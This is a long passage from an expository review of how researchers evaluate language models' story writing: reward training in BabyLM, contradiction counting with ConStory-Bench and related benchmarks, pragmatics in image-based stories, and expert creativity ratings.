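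The experiment lacks a systematic comparison with human judgement. The developers looked at stories while choosing the teacher and adjusting its instructions, but they didn't collect human ratings of the final stories, and they say that human annotation would strengthen the approach. This matters more here than in TinyStories, where GPT-4's mistakes might have distorted a comparison between models, but no model had been trained to get higher marks from GPT-4. When the same teacher trains and evaluates the student, training increases whatever the teacher rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake, and the evaluation counts all of it as progress.

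### The same experiment with human judges

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already tried something similar with human judges in *BabyStories*. They trained two GPT-2 models, with 125 million and 774 million parameters, from scratch on the 100 million BabyLM words.

Zhao and colleagues had each model write two stories for each of 100 opening sentences. Two graduate students then picked the best and worst of the four stories for each opening. Each decision yields five comparisons, because the best story beats the other three and the two middle stories both beat the worst. The students agreed only moderately at first (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and settled their differences by discussion. Zhao and colleagues used the resulting 500 comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts which of two stories people would prefer.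 That model then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

For the evaluation, they used 100 new openings from the collection of five-sentence stories behind the Story Cloze Test. A graduate student marked the continuations out of ten:

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening | Plot coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before | 7.84 | 6.11 | 3.49 | 1.94 |
| Small, after | 6.82 | 5.66 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
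| Large, before | 7.65 | 6.23 | 3.94 | 2.35 |
| Large, after | 7.62 | 6.21 | 4.48 | 2.87 |

The large model became more consistent and somewhat more coherent, while its grammar and its BLiMP average of 73.9 stayed the same. Mayer Martins and colleagues report this pattern, and these results are better evidence for it because a person did the marking and the openings were new. The evidence is still weak, since there was only one rater, the gain in plot coherence could fairly easily be chance (p < 0.1), and 2.87 out of 10 is a very low mark.

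The large model's average on a set of comprehension tasks also rose, from 61.7 to 66.8, but two of the eleven tasks account for the entire rise. Scores that vary this much are a good reason to ignore the 0.7 points that the Göttingen student lost on GLUE.

Zhao and colleagues' printed examples are as odd as the Göttingen ones. In one opening, the narrator drives into a McDonald's. After training, the large model continued, "I didn't know how to drive, but I thought it was great fun." The rater gave this 7 for plot coherence and gave 1 to the version from before training, in which the narrator suddenly had to go back to work. Another continuation, in which someone looks at an aquarium full of fish and says, "I'm going to tell you a story," also got a 7. So human raters, like Llama, can give high marks to a text that only announces a story.

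Zhao and colleagues' small model got worse after reinforcement learning. Its stories became long and repetitive, and its grammar score fell by a whole point. The researchers suspect that a model needs a minimum size to benefit from this kind of feedback. If so, the Göttingen student shouldn't have improved, because it has the same design and is nearly the same size.

There are two plausible explanations. One is that the Göttingen student received far more feedback, with marks for 331,200 stories from a capable teacher, whereas the reward model in *BabyStories* was trained to predict what people like from only 100 decisions. A poor reward model could easily have pushed a small model in the wrong direction. The other is that the Göttingen student improved mainly by Llama's standards, and a person marking its stories on new openings would have been as unimpressed as the rater in *BabyStories*.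 Several raters would do much to settle the question if they marked a few hundred shuffled stories from before and after training without knowing which were which.

### Results from the BabyLM challenge

The Göttingen entry narrowly won the 2025 challenge's new interaction track, in which small models could learn from larger ones. Charpentier and colleagues report an overall average of 37.6 for the entry and 37.3 for the SimPO model. None of the tests involved writing a story, so the win is not evidence of better storytelling.

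The experiment isn't strong evidence for marks over corrections either. The student already scored 5.4 points higher than the SimPO model on BLiMP before its first story, and story training added 0.01. Most of the lead on that test therefore comes from pretraining. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with marks and the other with corrections. In principle, corrections should teach more because they show the student a better continuation, while a mark of 1 for coherence doesn't show which sentence went wrong.

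Training on a language model's marks has not worked reliably elsewhere. The llamalogue team tried several rewards for conversational replies, including one in which another language model scored from 0 to 5 how well a reply fitted the context. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* reports that reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used in Göttingen, had mixed or harmful effects. A simpler method, in which the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies, helped on the team's own test of dialogue. The version that used the language model's score averaged 28.5 in the challenge.

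The organisers concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as training on natural text. Their best model in the text-only track for 100 million words averaged 43.5, nearly six points more than the Göttingen entry, though it had a better design than GPT-2. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), their call for the next challenge, drops the interaction track and adds one for several languages. It still cites the Göttingen experiment as an example of one model giving another feedback.

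*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) examines the neglected question of whether the judge scores stories well. The researchers also trained models with rewards for their stories, but the task was to retell an existing story after one event had changed. For instance, if Jonas had stayed at home while Ada baked, she would need another plan for keeping the cake secret, so a model couldn't succeed by reciting a familiar plot. The researchers had people label the stages of each story, from the initial balance through its disruption, and used these labels to evaluate possible reward models. Such labels would make it easy to identify a judge that gives full marks to a text in which nothing happens.

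## Contradictions in long stories: ConStory-Bench

Researchers can list and count a story's internal contradictions instead of grading its coherence. This measures only consistency, which is one component of coherence, but each contradiction is listed with quotations that anyone can check. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, ConStory-Bench, in *Lost in Stories*, and several later papers have adopted it.

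ConStory-Bench consists of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, about a hundred times as long as those in the Göttingen experiment. Some prompts give only a premise, and others ask the model to continue an opening, expand an outline, or connect a given beginning and ending. In one prompt, the manager of a pizza restaurant in rural Alaska makes a delivery himself and runs into a bull moose. Writing a story this long requires a lot of situation modelling, because a detail from the second page may matter on the twentieth.

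### Finding the contradictions

Li and colleagues sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. These are examples that their checker reported in models' stories:

| Category | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, causes, abandoned plot lines | The label on a box of donated books says 1983, but Caroline remembers the donation from the late 1970s |
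| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, skills | A narrator has hitchhiked since "a full decade before the millennium turned", but later says "About six years" |
| World-building and setting | Rules of the world, social norms, geography | A narrator lives under a ruined opera house, which is later "alive with anticipation" |
| Factual details | Appearance, names, numbers | Dorian has blue eyes, but later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes" |
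| Narrative and style | Viewpoint, tone, style | One paragraph contains both "The cabin trembled under the weight of Froshi's grief" and "I stood frozen" |

In Ada's story, the twelve plates would be a factual error, and Jonas's knowledge of the cake would be an error of characterisation.

The checker is o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with separate instructions for each category. It first extracts passages that might conflict, such as descriptions of Dorian's eyes, then compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. It reports every contradiction in a standard format, with the quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason for the verdict.

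### Two ways to score a story

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues divide by length:

consistency error density = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

One error in a 9,000-word story gives a density of 1.11. A model's score is its average density over all its stories, so a short story counts as much as a long one. (The paper's own worked example instead divides the total errors by the total words. For its five stories this gives 1.83, whereas averaging gives 1.43. The published scores seem to be averages.)

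A story with no reported errors has a density of zero even if it stops after a page. Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which takes length into account:

length-aware score = number of words / (1 + number of errors)

They rank all the models' stories for a prompt by this score, then average each model's ranks. Here are four invented stories for one prompt:

| Words | Errors | Error density | Length-aware score | Rank |
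|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 1 | 0.77 | 6,500 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 1.11 | 4,500 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 4 |

The shortest story ties for the best density but comes last on rank. The longest comes first, even though it contains an error and the prompt asked for at most 10,000 words. For most models, more than half of the stories have no reported errors, so ranking those stories just sorts them by length.

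### Results for the models of 2025

Li and colleagues tested models and writing systems from 2025 and earlier. These are some of the results, with lower numbers better for density and rank:

| Model or system | Error density | Average rank | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 3.05 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 7.79 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 4.9 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
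| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 17.59 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 6.94 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 18.07 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 18.88 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

(The ranks come from the paper's table. Its text gives 2.80 for GPT-5-Reasoning and 4.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o both average 0.09 errors per story, or about one error in eleven stories. But GPT-4o writes only a seventh as much, and none of its stories reached 3,000 words. DOME, a system that writes from an outline and keeps a memory of events, has more than three times the error density of Gemini 2.5 Pro but a better rank, because its stories are longer. Anyone choosing between those two would need to decide how much they value longer stories.

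Most of the errors involve factual details or the timeline. Models tend to do worse when they have to invent the whole story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error density of 0.670 when given only a premise and 0.387 when continuing an opening.

### Position and uncertainty

For most of the error subtypes that Li and colleagues analysed, the story states a fact about a fifth of the way through and contradicts it before the halfway point. The average distance between the fact and the contradiction is 31% of the story for errors of geography, such as a town that changes location. That is about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions of viewpoint, such as a slip from "I" to "she", it is only 4.7%, or about 420 words.

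So many contradictions come before the middle of the story, which is odd because later parts have more earlier facts to contradict. If the two conflicting statements were placed at random, the second would on average be two-thirds of the way through. Models may make more of these errors early on, but the checker may also miss more contradictions in the later parts.

Li and colleagues also looked for a link between errors and the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and one bit when it is choosing between two equally likely tokens. In stories by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in passages with errors and 1.07 bits overall. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.28 and 1.14. Li and colleagues suggest that a writing system could check its facts whenever uncertainty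 rises.

That might work, but the comparison doesn't show that uncertainty is a sign of error. Passages with names, dates and colours are probably less predictable than the rest of a story even when they are correct. A better test would compare passages that contain errors with passages that state such facts correctly.

### What the checker gets wrong

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them. It did best on factual errors, finding 62.5%, and worst on errors of narrative and style, finding 35%. Two professional web novelists found only 14% of the errors on average, but they earned a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days, so a careful reader could probably do much better.

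The checker also made 72 reports that matched no deliberate error, or 0.36 per story, which is about as many as all its reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the 72 may be real errors, but false alarms could make up a substantial part of the low counts for the best models.

Several of the published examples look like false alarms too. Someone who started hitchhiking ten years before the millennium could truthfully say in 1996 that they had been doing it for "about six years". An opera house that is now a ruin may have been full on the night the narrator remembers. And a first-person narrator can describe a trembling cabin without saying "I". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise. If a detective story gives a false account of the murder and corrects it in the last chapter, the checker may count the solution as an error.

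### Stories as long as a novel

Dividing by length is fair only if the checker finds as large a share of the errors in a long story as in a short one. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found strong signs that it doesn't. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro list the contradictions in complete stories by an early version of their own writing system:

| Target length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Per 10,000 words |
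|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The density halves, but there is no reason to think the system became more consistent as it wrote more. Wan and Chen say the density falls because a judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. To test whether it could still connect distant passages, they planted 120 contradictions, some with their two halves about 101,000 words apart. The judge reported all of them, but they were very conspicuous. It also wrongly reported a contradiction of the type being tested in a quarter of the 24 pairs of consistent statements.

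The counting method also matters. Wan and Chen point out that the original code counts subtypes, so a character whose eyes change colour five times adds only one error. Counting every report instead would overstate the number of errors, because their judge reported a single planted contradiction under about four subtypes.

With their judge and instructions, 10,000-word stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go had 5.4 error subtypes per 10,000 words, 48 times the density of GPT-5-Reasoning on the original test. The later model is very unlikely to be 48 times worse, so densities from different papers can't be compared. *MUSE* (2026), for instance, used only 38 of the prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge.

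### Keeping a record of the story

One remedy for forgotten facts is to write them down. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, plans the chapters, then writes them one at a time while keeping a record of three things: each character's current state, important past events, and unresolved plot threads, such as an unexplained clue. Before writing each chapter, the model receives the outline and the record but not the earlier chapters, though it can search or reread them. It updates the record after each chapter.

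Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler system that rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two were about equal at 10,000 words. At 100,000 words, stories written with the record had 7.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, and those written with the summary had 9.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the record was better at every length.

In one pair of stories, the summary gets a character's birth year wrong. She says she was born in 1961, but the summary later gives the year as "approximately 1963", and a late chapter gives her birthday as 6 February 1963. A record can also make a mistake permanent. In another story, NSTAgent renamed Bishop Armitage as Bishop Haldane in a later chapter, entered the new name in the record, and used it from then on.

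*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a system that also records what each character believes. If Mara moves Leo's key while he is away, for example, a model given only the key's current location might write that he goes straight to the new place, just as Jonas goes straight to the cellar. With GPT-5 as the writer, the system had an error density of 0.185 on 200 stories, compared with 0.385 for the next-best memory system.

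In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further and check each scene before adding it to the record. Their system works out what must be true before and after the scene and what must not happen, then rewrites any sentences that break these conditions. They report that it cut error density by 51% to 87% in nearly every comparison with writing the story in one go.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because each comparison used only 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-Plus with a 3,000-word minimum, error density fell by 79%, but the published averages imply that the checker reported one error in each set of 20 stories. The density fell only because the error in the first set was in a story of about 3,000 words and the error in the second was in one of about 14,000.

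### Consistent stories in which little happens

A 9,000-word description of a woman sitting on an empty beach could have an error density of zero and rank very well. The benchmark counts abandoned plot lines as errors, but that doesn't penalize a story with no plot lines.

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency and richness separately. In its test, WSE-bench, a model tells an interactive story in up to 20 steps, and a fixed procedure chooses what the main character tries to do next. A step counts as a contradiction only if the story has clearly established a fact, the new text clearly conflicts with it, and nothing explains the change. The consistency score is based on the estimated percentage of stories still free of contradictions at each step, averaged over the steps.

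Richness combines how often something important happens (Q) with how varied these developments are (B), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

richness = 100 × √(Q × B)

A story with constant fights and little else might have a Q of 0.9 and a B of 0.1. Its richness would be 30, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. A development that contradicts the story still counts towards richness and lowers only the consistency score.

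Among six leading models from the first part of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average consistency score, at 99.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest richness score, at 68.0. Grok 4.3 completed nearly all its steps but scored only 40.8 for richness. Chen and colleagues also gave each minor character a separate copy of the model to propose actions, which raised richness by 14.6 points and lowered consistency by only 2.7.

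A score of 99.0 is hard to reconcile with the roughly seven contradictions per 10,000 words that Wan and Chen's judge reported for GPT-5.6 Luna. The two studies used different models, tasks and standards of proof. Chen and colleagues required a majority of three judges to agree on an explicit conflict, and this method matched human verdicts on 85.7% of a separate sample of stories. Wan and Chen counted every contradiction that a single judge listed. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same stories, or on stories by the leading models of late 2026.

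Short tests may also make the models look better than they are, because 56% of the contradictions that Chen and colleagues found in the leading models' stories first appeared after step 10.

Adding a structured record of the world had no reliable effect on consistency in WSE-bench, which seems to conflict with Wan and Chen's results. But in WSE-bench the model always had the full story so far, whereas Wan and Chen's writer saw earlier chapters only if it looked them up. A record probably helps most when the model can't see the whole story, and adds little when the original sentences are available.

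## Pragmatics in stories told from film images

A story without contradictions can still be tiresome to read if the writer explains what any reader would have guessed, or refers to people the reader has never met. Avoiding these faults takes pragmatics, which is partly formal and partly functional competence. Here is a short invented story:

> A woman ran into a bakery at closing time. The baker pointed at the empty shelves. She showed him a photo of a boy in a paper crown, and he switched the oven back on.

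The story first calls the woman "a woman" because the reader doesn't know her, and then "she". It calls the baker "the baker" from the start because readers expect a bakery to have one. It doesn't say that the cakes have sold out, that it is the boy's birthday or that the baker feels sorry for him, but most readers will work this out. Other versions would be just as grammatical but could confuse or bore readers. If the story began with "The woman", they might think they had missed an earlier mention of her. If the second sentence began with "A baker", they might take him for another customer. One explanation such as "because he had no cakes left" would do no harm, but one in every sentence would be tedious.

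### Stories for the same pictures

*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares stories that people and models wrote for the same film stills. Because the pictures determine the characters and setting, a model can't make the task easier by choosing a simple scene, such as one person on an empty beach.

The researchers took 60 image sequences, usually of five or six images each, from a published collection that includes a human story for every sequence. They gave five models the images, the characters' names where available, and nearly the same instructions as the human writers. One sequence shows a pupil called Reese and her teacher, Matthew. The human writer begins by saying that nobody else in the class knows the answer, which a picture can't show. GPT-4o begins, "In a lively classroom, Reese eagerly raises her hand".

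Software then scored each story on five measures. The first is coreference continuity. A coreference chain is all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The bakery story has one chain for the woman ("A woman", "She") and one for the baker ("The baker", "him", "he"). The average chain has 2.5 mentions, and dividing by the number of chains gives 1.25. The score is the hyperbolic tangent of this number, which keeps it below 1. Here it is 0.85. A high score means the story keeps returning to a few people or things.

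The second measure concerns implicit discourse relations, which are links between parts of a text that no connecting word marks. A classifier labels the link between the text for one image and the text for the next, for example as temporal or causal.

These are the five calculations and the scores with the original, short instructions:

| Measure | Calculation | People | GPT-4o | All five models |
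|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference continuity | Mentions per chain / number of chains | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Implicit discourse relations | Kinds of link / number of links | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Topic change | Changes of topic / number of chances to change | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Character persistence | How steadily a character appears / how far apart the first and last mentions are | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.08–0.38 |
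| Visual grounding of characters | Match between characters in text and images / how closely the text describes the images | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15–0.58 |
| Average | Sum of the five / 5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.32–0.46 |

Ilinykh and colleagues also calculated the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product), which falls sharply if any one score is very low. People averaged 0.36 and the best models 0.32. Llama 4 Scout got only 0.06, perhaps because it often left out the characters' names. A story in which the software finds no matching name gets zero for persistence.

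In a second round, a longer prompt asked for a story that was worth telling, coherent across the images, and consistent in how it referred to characters. Online workers wrote three new stories for each sequence. On the 54 sequences the researchers kept, people scored 0.50 with the short prompt and the best models scored 0.45. With the long prompt, people scored 0.48 and GPT-4o scored 0.46.

### Whether the human stories are more coherent

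Lappin, who co-wrote the study, concludes that human stories are more cohesive than those of models. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers calculated that sixty sequences are enough to detect a medium-sized difference, but the gap between GPT-4o and humans with the long prompt was only 0.012. Scores varied by about 0.11 from story to story, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The long prompt didn't help every model. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL fell slightly further behind, and only Llama 4 Scout, which had started far behind, narrowed its gap by a statistically reliable amount. None of the five models tested is among the leading models of late 2026.

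Part of the human lead comes from people writing shorter stories. With the short prompt, people wrote 76 words on average and the models 177. A longer story usually mentions more people and things, which lowers the coreference score. With the long prompt, people wrote 165 words and their coreference score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.64 to 0.66, so most of the gap on that measure disappeared.

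The choice of sequences may have widened the gap between human and model stories. Ilinykh and colleagues suspected that some of the paid writers had used AI, so they trained a program to tell the two kinds of story apart. They dropped six sequences in which the program gave one of the human stories at least a 90% probability of having been written by a model. This was a sensible precaution, but it also excludes stories by people who happen to write like a model.

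A more basic problem is that some of the measures may not reflect coherence. Glosser and Deser gave patients with Alzheimer's disease low marks for leaving the topic, whereas here a story scores higher each time it changes topic. Variety of links is just as debatable. In a story where a dog barks, a horse bolts, its cart tips over and the apples roll into a river, every link is causal. Because it has only one kind of link, the story gets the lowest variety score possible for its length, even though its events are closely connected.

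Character persistence can also score a character who disappears early above one who appears in nearly every image. In a story for six images, a character who appears only in the first two gets a perfect 1 before squeezing, because the steadiness and the distance are both 1/5, while one who is missing only from the fourth image gets 0.6. The study didn't ask readers which stories they found more coherent, so it is unclear whether a higher average means a better story.

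*Not (yet) the whole story* (2024), an earlier paper on stories for images, scores a model's story and a human one on coherence, visual grounding and repetition, then averages the differences between their scores. A model loses marks for scoring above the human story as well as below it, so a higher score isn't always treated as better. However, this method makes the human story the ideal even when it is dull.

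About 14% of the links in human stories were causal, compared with less than 2% in any model's stories. Nearly every link in the models' stories introduced something that happened next, happened as well, or added detail. This fits the complaint that models describe pictures instead of telling a story. But the models wrote more than twice as much text per image, so they may have put some causes and effects under the same image, where this measure doesn't count them.

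A larger study by the same group, *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative* (Ilinykh, Lappin and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence about characters. It compares human stories with those of seven models for 3,786 image sequences. When two neighbouring sentences both mentioned characters, people changed the whole cast 27% of the time, while the models did so 37% to 57% of the time. The bakery story changes its whole cast once, between its first two sentences. Story length can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the whole cast 48% of the time in stories that averaged 105 words, not many more than the human average of 85.

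The models used more than one form for a character, such as "Reese" and then "she", about as often as people did (57% to 65% of characters, compared with 65% for people). This only shows that the form changed at least once, not whether a reader could tell who "she" was.

### Less predictable stories

Ilinykh and colleagues also used three of the models in their 2026 study to measure the perplexity of the stories. A perplexity of ten means that a model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

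| Measured by | People, short prompt | People, long prompt | Models, short prompt | Models, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.6 | 11.5 | 3.1–4.3 | 2.7–4.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.0 | 20.9 | 1.8–18.0 | 1.7–14.4 |
| InternVL3 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 2.4–5.9 | 3.4–5.1 |

The human stories were less predictable in every comparison. Some may have been in the models' training data, which should have made them easier to predict, so the difference is probably real. Lappin suggests that these results and the coherence scores may support the intuition that human stories are more original and reflect deeper understanding.

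High perplexity alone is poor evidence of good pragmatics. In the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, a sentence became more unexpected when it contradicted the story, and a spelling mistake would probably have the same effect. The models also wrote their stories at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely words more than the models' own probabilities do, so some of the stories' predictability comes from the researchers' choice of setting. Good pragmatics might raise perplexity too, since the photo of a boy in a paper crown is surprising until the reader works out why the woman wants a cake.

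### "A" and "the" in children's conversation

The choice between "a" and "the" is a more direct test of whether a model takes account of what has already been mentioned. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) tested this choice in 45 models with fewer than a billion parameters. They used conversations between twelve mothers and their two- to three-year-old children, not stories. They hid "a" or "the" in something a child had said, gave the model the conversation so far, and measured the probability it assigned to each word.

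Vázquez Martínez and Yang's grammar test checks whether a speaker combines "a" and "the" freely with nouns. It measures the overlap, which is the proportion of nouns that occur with both words. Even a fluent speaker has a low overlap, because most nouns are rare and many favour one of the two words. For example, people usually say "the bathroom" but "a bath". Vázquez Martínez and Yang therefore calculated the overlap to expect from someone who has mastered the rule, given how many nouns are in the sample and how strongly they favour one word. For the children, the expected overlap was 0.242 and the actual overlap was 0.251.

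The discourse test covers cases where the mother has just used a noun and the child repeats it. One mother asked whether her child had ever had "an itch", and the child replied, "That's the itch over there." The change from "an" to "the" is right because the child means a particular itch. Another mother asked, "Is it the dog or the little boy?" Her child replied that "the dog" wouldn't stand up properly. Changing "the" to "a" here would have been grammatical but strange. Adults talking to each other change the article in 21.5% of such cases, and the children did so in 22.6%.

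Thirty models passed the grammar test, but only two passed both tests. One was trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion, whereas the children had heard roughly 10 to 20 million. Two models trained on about 10 million words passed the grammar test but changed the word about 43% of the time, as if what the mother said had made no difference.

That result is a clear failure, but a pass is weaker evidence because the discourse test measures only how often a model changes the word. A model could pass by changing it at the right rate in the wrong places. A small difference in rate can also separate a pass from a failure. One model passed at 23.9%, while another failed at 24.7% even though it agreed with the children's choices 90% of the time.

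### What a character can know

A storyteller also has to keep track of what each character knows. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 very short stories, each containing a fact that a character can't know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops beside a badly injured person, out of Mark's sight. Mark calls the dog and gets no response. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or phone for help.

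Two people answered 50 questions each and got 92% right. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 69%, and GPT-5.4 got 61%. Guessing would give 50%. Scores were similar when models had to write the next action themselves, so they would probably make the same mistake in their stories, as when Jonas goes to the cellar.

When the researchers told the models to pay attention to what the character knew, scores rose by an average of nearly 15 points, and the best reached 85%. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the models don't yet understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. It seems more likely that the models partly understand this but often fail to apply it unless reminded. Pragmatics may also explain some of the errors. Writers seldom mention a bleeding stranger for no reason, so a model might expect Mark to find him. But the human participants read the same stories and rarely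 made this mistake.

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) used computer-generated stories to test understanding of characters' beliefs separately from situation modelling. Most models were better at tracking what had happened than what the characters believed or wanted.

### Implied meaning

These tests have models read a story, fill a gap or supply one action. Pragmatics is harder to measure than consistency in a complete story, because a checker can't simply list what the writer left out. Researchers can ask experts about a story's subtext, or implied meaning, but *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) introduces tests with a definite outcome.

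In one test, based on the board game Dixit, a player chooses a picture and gives a clue that some, but not all, of the other players should solve. GPT-5 chose a many-headed dragon and gave the clue "Too many heads of department". About three-quarters of GPT-5's clues were so obvious that every other player solved them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall score, gave clues this obvious 59% of the time.

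Players can do better by using common ground, the knowledge that two people share and know they share. Ahuja and colleagues gave two players the same set of stories to allude to. When the researchers told GPT-5 that the other player had the same stories, 93% of its clues referred to them. When they didn't tell it, only 20% did, although GPT-5 could have worked out from earlier rounds that the stories were shared. Like GPT-5 in the second case, a storyteller usually has to guess what readers know.

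The Aesopian Author is the test closest to ordinary fiction. A model writes up to ten stories about a banned subject, such as democracy. It succeeds if a critic recognises the subject while an inquisitor thinks the story is about an approved one, such as praise of the monarch. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both readers. The critic has all the author's earlier stories, while the inquisitor has a profile of the author and a record of its own past verdicts.

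GPT-5 did best, with an average of 2.2 successes out of ten. A control author that wrote only about the approved subject still scored 0.4, because the critic sometimes found dissent where there was none. GPT-5 succeeded only when it abandoned stories for other forms, such as dry official manuals, which the inquisitor took at face value and the critic read as parody. No people took part, so it is unclear how many stories a skilled human writer would get past the same inquisitor.

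## Creativity judged by experts: the Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Psychologists usually define creativity as the ability to produce something both new and valuable, and many add that it should be surprising. It is easy to be only new or only valuable. In the story about Ada's cake, putting candles in a hot oven to keep them firm may well be new, but it makes the story worse. A version in which Jonas comes home, sees the cake and is delighted would make sense, but the plot is familiar.

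Creativity in this sense doesn't clearly belong to functional competence, since people use language well every day without inventing fiction. But the two overlap, because an incoherent story usually has little value and a twist works only if it fits what the reader already knows. A low creativity score might therefore come from poor functional competence, or from a lack of originality that most competent speakers share. To tell which, we need to know what the judges were assessing.

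### From four dimensions to fourteen questions

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) bases its test of creative writing on the much older Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which include tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. The Torrance tests measure fluency (how many meaningful ideas a person has), flexibility (how many different kinds of ideas), originality (how unusual the ideas are) and elaboration (how detailed they are).

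Those tests measure how people come up with ideas, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to judge finished stories. They followed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which is based on the idea that the best measure of creativity in any field is the collective judgement of its experts. They asked eight experts, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, how they would recognise each of the four dimensions in a short story. The experts proposed 126 measures, which the researchers merged into fourteen yes-or-no questions, five for fluency and three for each of the other dimensions. These questions make up the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, and a story's score is the number it passes.

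One question is whether the story has subtext as well as a surface meaning. The researchers' example is Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple argue about an abortion without naming it.

"Fluency" in this test no longer refers to the number of ideas. Its five questions cover coherence, pacing, the balance between scene and summary, figurative language, and the ending. Only three of the test's fourteen questions are about originality. The test is a broad measure of literary quality, and some of its questions, such as those on coherence and subtext, concern functional competence.

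### Professionals against the models of 2023

For the comparison, Chakrabarty and colleagues chose twelve stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summed up each plot in one sentence, and three models then wrote a story from each summary. Their first attempts were usually too short, so the researchers had them expand the stories, in up to twenty rounds, until each was within 200 words of the original.

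Ten new experts judged the results: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers. They read the stories in groups of four, in random order and without the authors' names, and three experts judged each group. These are the percentages of "yes" answers for seven of the questions:

| Question | Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
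| Do the parts form a unified, satisfying whole? | Fluency | 22.2 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 91.7 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | Fluency | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 |
| Are the turns surprising and appropriate? | Flexibility | 11.1 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 88.9 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | Originality | 2.8 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 91.7 |
| Is its form original? | Originality | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| Is its world believable to the senses? | Elaboration | 16.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 94.4 |
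| Does it have subtext? | Elaboration | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| All fourteen questions | | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 |

The experts also ranked the four stories in each group, and put the professional's first in 32 of 36 rankings.

Claude 1.3 passed the coherence question more than half the time but passed the subtext question in only two of 36 verdicts. One expert quoted a model's story in which Max asks Sarah, "How do we navigate this complexity without unraveling everything we've built?" The expert thought the line made some sense as clumsy exposition, but none as something one person would say to another. The experts also complained of figurative language that was grammatical but meaningless. In these cases the models used language badly despite their good grammar, so here the test does detect some functional competence.

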